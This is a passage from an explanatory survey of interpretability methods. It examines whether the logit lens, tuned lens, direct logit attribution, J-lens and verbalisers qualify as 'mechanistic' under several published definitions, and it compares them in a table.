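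The same expansion shows how finely each readout divides a computation. Suppose a model has two layers with two heads each, and hold the attention weights fixed. There are nine paths from input to output: the direct path, four that pass through one head, and four that pass through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. After layer 1, the logit lens gives the sum of the direct path and the two paths through first-layer heads. Direct logit attribution groups all nine paths by their last component, which gives five numbers. Each second-layer head's number still combines three paths, so it doesn't show whether the head used the original embedding or something a first-layer head had written. Even separating all nine paths wouldn't explain why the heads attend where they do.

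### Four uses of one word

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some of a model's variables into others and so explain at least part of how the model gets from input to output. This sense excludes studies that only correlate activations with inputs or outputs. The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's activations or weights.

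Some researchers want an even stricter causal definition, under which an explanation must cover the whole path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the field's early work, including the work on induction heads. On the input "ABABA", the induction-head account explains how the model finds what followed "A" earlier, but not how it recognizes a repeating two-token pattern.

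The logit lens easily meets the broad technical definition but does not meet the narrow one on its own. Saphra and Wiegreffe place it in the history of probing as a design that reflects the model's own processing. They report that critics have faulted it, like earlier probes, for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation.

The other two senses are cultural. In the narrow one, "mechanistic" refers to work by a particular community, whatever its methods. Many of its members entered the field from outside language research, and often from outside machine learning, because they feared AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums such as LessWrong, and in chat groups. Many academics who already studied language models this way didn't know about the community, and some later complained that it was reinventing their methods. The label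 also attracted students and funding, and many of those academics adopted it. In the broad cultural sense, "mechanistic" now covers all interpretability research.

nostalgebraist published the logit lens on LessWrong, so it fits the narrow cultural sense well, although it appeared before the Circuits researchers had turned to language. But this sense can produce odd results. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to a 2022 guide in which Nanda classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper that the guide credited with the technique. A label that depends on who did the work is no help in judging how strong the evidence is.

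### Four criteria for an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter test that applies to explanations rather than to tools or communities. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the larger system around it, which may include a sampling method, external tools or written reasoning. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example, the claim that the aether pushed a pen off a desk fails this test because the aether does not exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain of causes. "Metals expand when heated" only states a law, but saying that heated atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart explains how the expansion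 happens. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that a test could contradict.

The claim that the model expects "trumpet" at layer 20 is model-level, but whether it is ontic is less clear. The vector and the unembedding matrix are real, but the "expectation" may not be. For example, when DeepSeek V3 stored the atomic number 74 among a row of dots, the lens decoded a number that was not a guess about the next token. The claim isn't causal-mechanistic, because it doesn't describe how "trumpet" got there or what happens to it later. It is falsifiable only if it means more than that the lens ranked "trumpet" first. It might, for instance, imply that inserting this state into another run will make the model output "trumpet".

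Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate states it predicts also match the model's activations, layer by layer. A prediction trajectory can't be explanatorily faithful, because the lens takes the activations as input rather than predicting them.

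They adapt three criteria from a 2023 paper by Harding for deciding whether an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and changing the activation must be able to make the model misrepresent the property. A lens reading is evidence only that the activation carries the information. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed, which is evidence that the model also used the information and could be made to misrepresent the property.

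Requiring a causal chain without gaps may be too strict. The indirect-object circuit keeps only 87% of the model's original margin, yet it is one of the field's standard examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that a network can be interpreted only at some level of precision, chosen to suit the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model can tolerate larger gaps than someone who has to guarantee its safety. In practice, then, explanations can meet this criterion to different degrees.

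Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), also takes a broader view of which tools count as mechanistic. It includes clustering and sparse autoencoders among the mechanistic methods it reviews, though neither traces a causal chain by itself. The logit lens could count as a mechanistic method in the same way, because it contributes to an explanation. The paper also describes a case in which two teams explained how a network solves the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid but contradicted each other, so even an explanation of the right kind can be wrong.

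Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't intend "mechanistic" as praise. They think methods outside their definition, such as reading a model's written reasoning, may prove useful in practice.

### Where surveys put the lenses

Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, adopt the broad technical definition. They list vocabulary projection, their name for the logit lens and its relatives, first among their main techniques, followed by interventions and sparse autoencoders, and they put probing under "Others". The definition doesn't justify treating probes and lenses differently, since it covers both equally well. The strength of the evidence doesn't justify it either, because they warn that vocabulary projection, like probing, shows only correlations.

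Bereska and Gavves sort methods by whether they observe a network or intervene in it. Probing, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders are all observational, and many observational methods are older than mechanistic interpretability. They say researchers now use these methods for a different purpose. Earlier researchers mostly used probes to look for high-level concepts, such as parts of speech, while mechanistic researchers use them to uncover computations. Bereska and Gavves admit that this distinction is not clear-cut. If purpose decides whether a method is mechanistic, the same probe on the same layer can be mechanistic in one paper and not in another.

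*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) also groups probes and lenses together, this time under "feature localization". The logit lens fits awkwardly there because the paper describes feature localization as characterizing individual neurons, while the lens usually decodes the whole residual stream, to which every earlier component has contributed. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a large academic database, for "mechanistic interpretability" in April 2025, they found only 24 papers, partly because many relevant papers don't use the phrase.

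*Understanding AI from the Inside* is the strictest of these surveys. It requires a mechanistic analysis to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. It describes the logit lens and the tuned lens as correlational, and it does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. A probe can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers then change the activations along the direction it found.

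By the same reasoning, the definition should exclude the logit lens and the tuned lens when researchers use them alone. But the survey doesn't apply the rule consistently. Elsewhere it lists token distributions among the forms that mechanistic understanding can take, and it gives a second definition that requires only studying internal computations in relation to behaviour.

The survey also treats the J-lens as more useful for interventions than the older lenses, for which it calls such uses "largely absent". That is too harsh. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to choose which neurons to turn up when they made GPT-2 less toxic. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps also sometimes worked with the older lenses' vectors, though less often than with J-lens vectors.

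### The case for including the logit lens

The logit lens applies one of the model's own matrices and needs no labels or training. A probe for parts of speech relies on a distinction made by linguists, which may not correspond to anything in the model's output step.

The lens also led directly to the study of components. Wang and colleagues applied the same multiplication to the outputs of single heads to study the name movers in GPT-2. It would be strange to call the multiplication mechanistic when it is applied to one head's output but not to the sum of many heads' outputs. A defender of the narrow definition could reply that patching, not decoding, made Wang and colleagues' analysis mechanistic.

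A stronger argument against calling the logit lens merely correlational is that each reading leaves out the later layers. The reading is therefore also the result of an intervention, though a drastic one that removes many layers at once. This makes Halawi and colleagues' result with false examples causal evidence about what GPT-J's late layers do together, but not about how the earlier layers produced their answer.

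This argument doesn't extend to the tuned lens, which replaces the later layers with a trained map. It partly extends to the J-lens, whose matrix averages the effects of small changes to a state.

### The case against

A lens reading depends only on the state it decodes. If two models reach the same state in different ways, their readings are identical.

In the three-token example, layer 2 added the vector (0.6, −0.1) on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". In one model, an attention head might add this vector because it attends to "Eiffel". In another, a feed-forward block might add the same vector whenever a text ends in "is in". On this prompt, the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 30% after layer 2 in both models. If the prompt named the Colosseum instead, the vector would change in the first model but not in the second.

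Direct logit attribution would distinguish these two models, because it scores attention and feed-forward blocks separately, but it wouldn't show why the head attended to "Eiffel". Running the lens on both prompts would also distinguish them, but the causal evidence would come from changing the prompt, and the lens would only measure the result.

The lens may also decode information that the model does not use. In Liang and Pan's three-layer model, the lens could decode an intermediate value from all six internal vectors, but the last two contributed nothing measurable to the answer. An explanation that relied on those two vectors would have been wrong, even though the lens could decode the value from them.

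This is a serious objection to treating a reading as an explanation, but a much weaker one to using the lens in mechanistic research. In their filler experiments, Brauer and colleagues used the lens to find where to intervene, and the intervention supported the causal claim.

The table applies the definitions to what each tool provides by itself, before a researcher adds an intervention.

| Definition | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Direct logit attribution | J-lens | Verbalisers |
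|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering (Elhage and colleagues) | No | No | In part | No | No |
| Narrow technical: causal mechanisms | No | No | In part | In part | No |
| Broad technical: any study of internals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural: one community's work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Broad cultural: all interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four criteria (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | No | No | No | No | No |

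Direct logit attribution partly meets the first two definitions because it describes the last step of the computation exactly, apart from the fixed divisor. It omits how a component computed its output and how that output affected later components. The J-lens measures only an average causal effect, which may be absent in a given context, as when the model kept writing Spanish after the swap to French.

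The four criteria pose an extra difficulty for verbalisers. A verbaliser's output, such as "the model suspects a test", may refer to something that doesn't exist in the network, and so not be ontic. It may also come from the verbaliser's own inferences about the text. Only some verbalisers meet the narrow cultural definition, because groups with different backgrounds developed them.

Under the two requirements in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a study that used any of these tools could qualify as mechanistic interpretability if it also changed the activations and measured the effect, which would change several of the entries.

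### Was it early, and is it bottom-up?

The logit lens is early by the standards of this field. It came out a year before Elhage and colleagues' definition, and Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular guides often begin their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. But researchers were reading hidden states well before then. Alain and Bengio were decoding intermediate layers in 2016, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes back much further, to work by Elman in 1991. Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to follow the hidden states of a small recurrent network from word to word as it read a sentence, whereas the logit lens follows them from layer to layer.

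The term "bottom-up", in the sense of starting from small components such as neurons, fits less well. Rai and colleagues take the contrast between bottom-up and top-down methods from Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on representation engineering, which is a top-down method. A researcher using representation engineering starts with a concept such as honesty, looks for how the network represents it, and then strengthens or weakens that representation.

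However, researchers do not use the terms consistently. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call all mechanistic methods top-down because the methods aim to explain a model's behaviour, but they also write in the same article that the field starts from low-level components and builds upward. Rai and colleagues concede that the distinction between the two approaches is often unclear in practice.

Unlike representation engineering, the logit lens doesn't require researchers to start with a chosen concept. But it reads the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many components and so is not a small unit. The possible readings are also fixed in advance, since the lens can only return tokens from the model's vocabulary.

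Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every interpretability method makes such assumptions. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that a network represents features as directions and that only a few are active at once. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer uses the same directions as the last one, and that a single token can express what the layer contains.

How a researcher uses the lens also matters. nostalgebraist looked through the top guesses without searching for a particular word. Wendler and colleagues chose "flower" and "花" in advance and tracked their probabilities through Llama 2. Donnelly and colleagues gave the J-lens a list of words about evaluation and measured how strongly it responded. These later studies are closer to a top-down search, although the decoding works the same way whether or not the researcher has a word in mind.

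Direct logit attribution starts from components, but the researcher must first choose a logit to explain. Geva and colleagues' decoding of neuron outputs best fits the description "bottom-up", because each vector belongs to a single neuron and the annotators named a concept only after reading the vector's top tokens.
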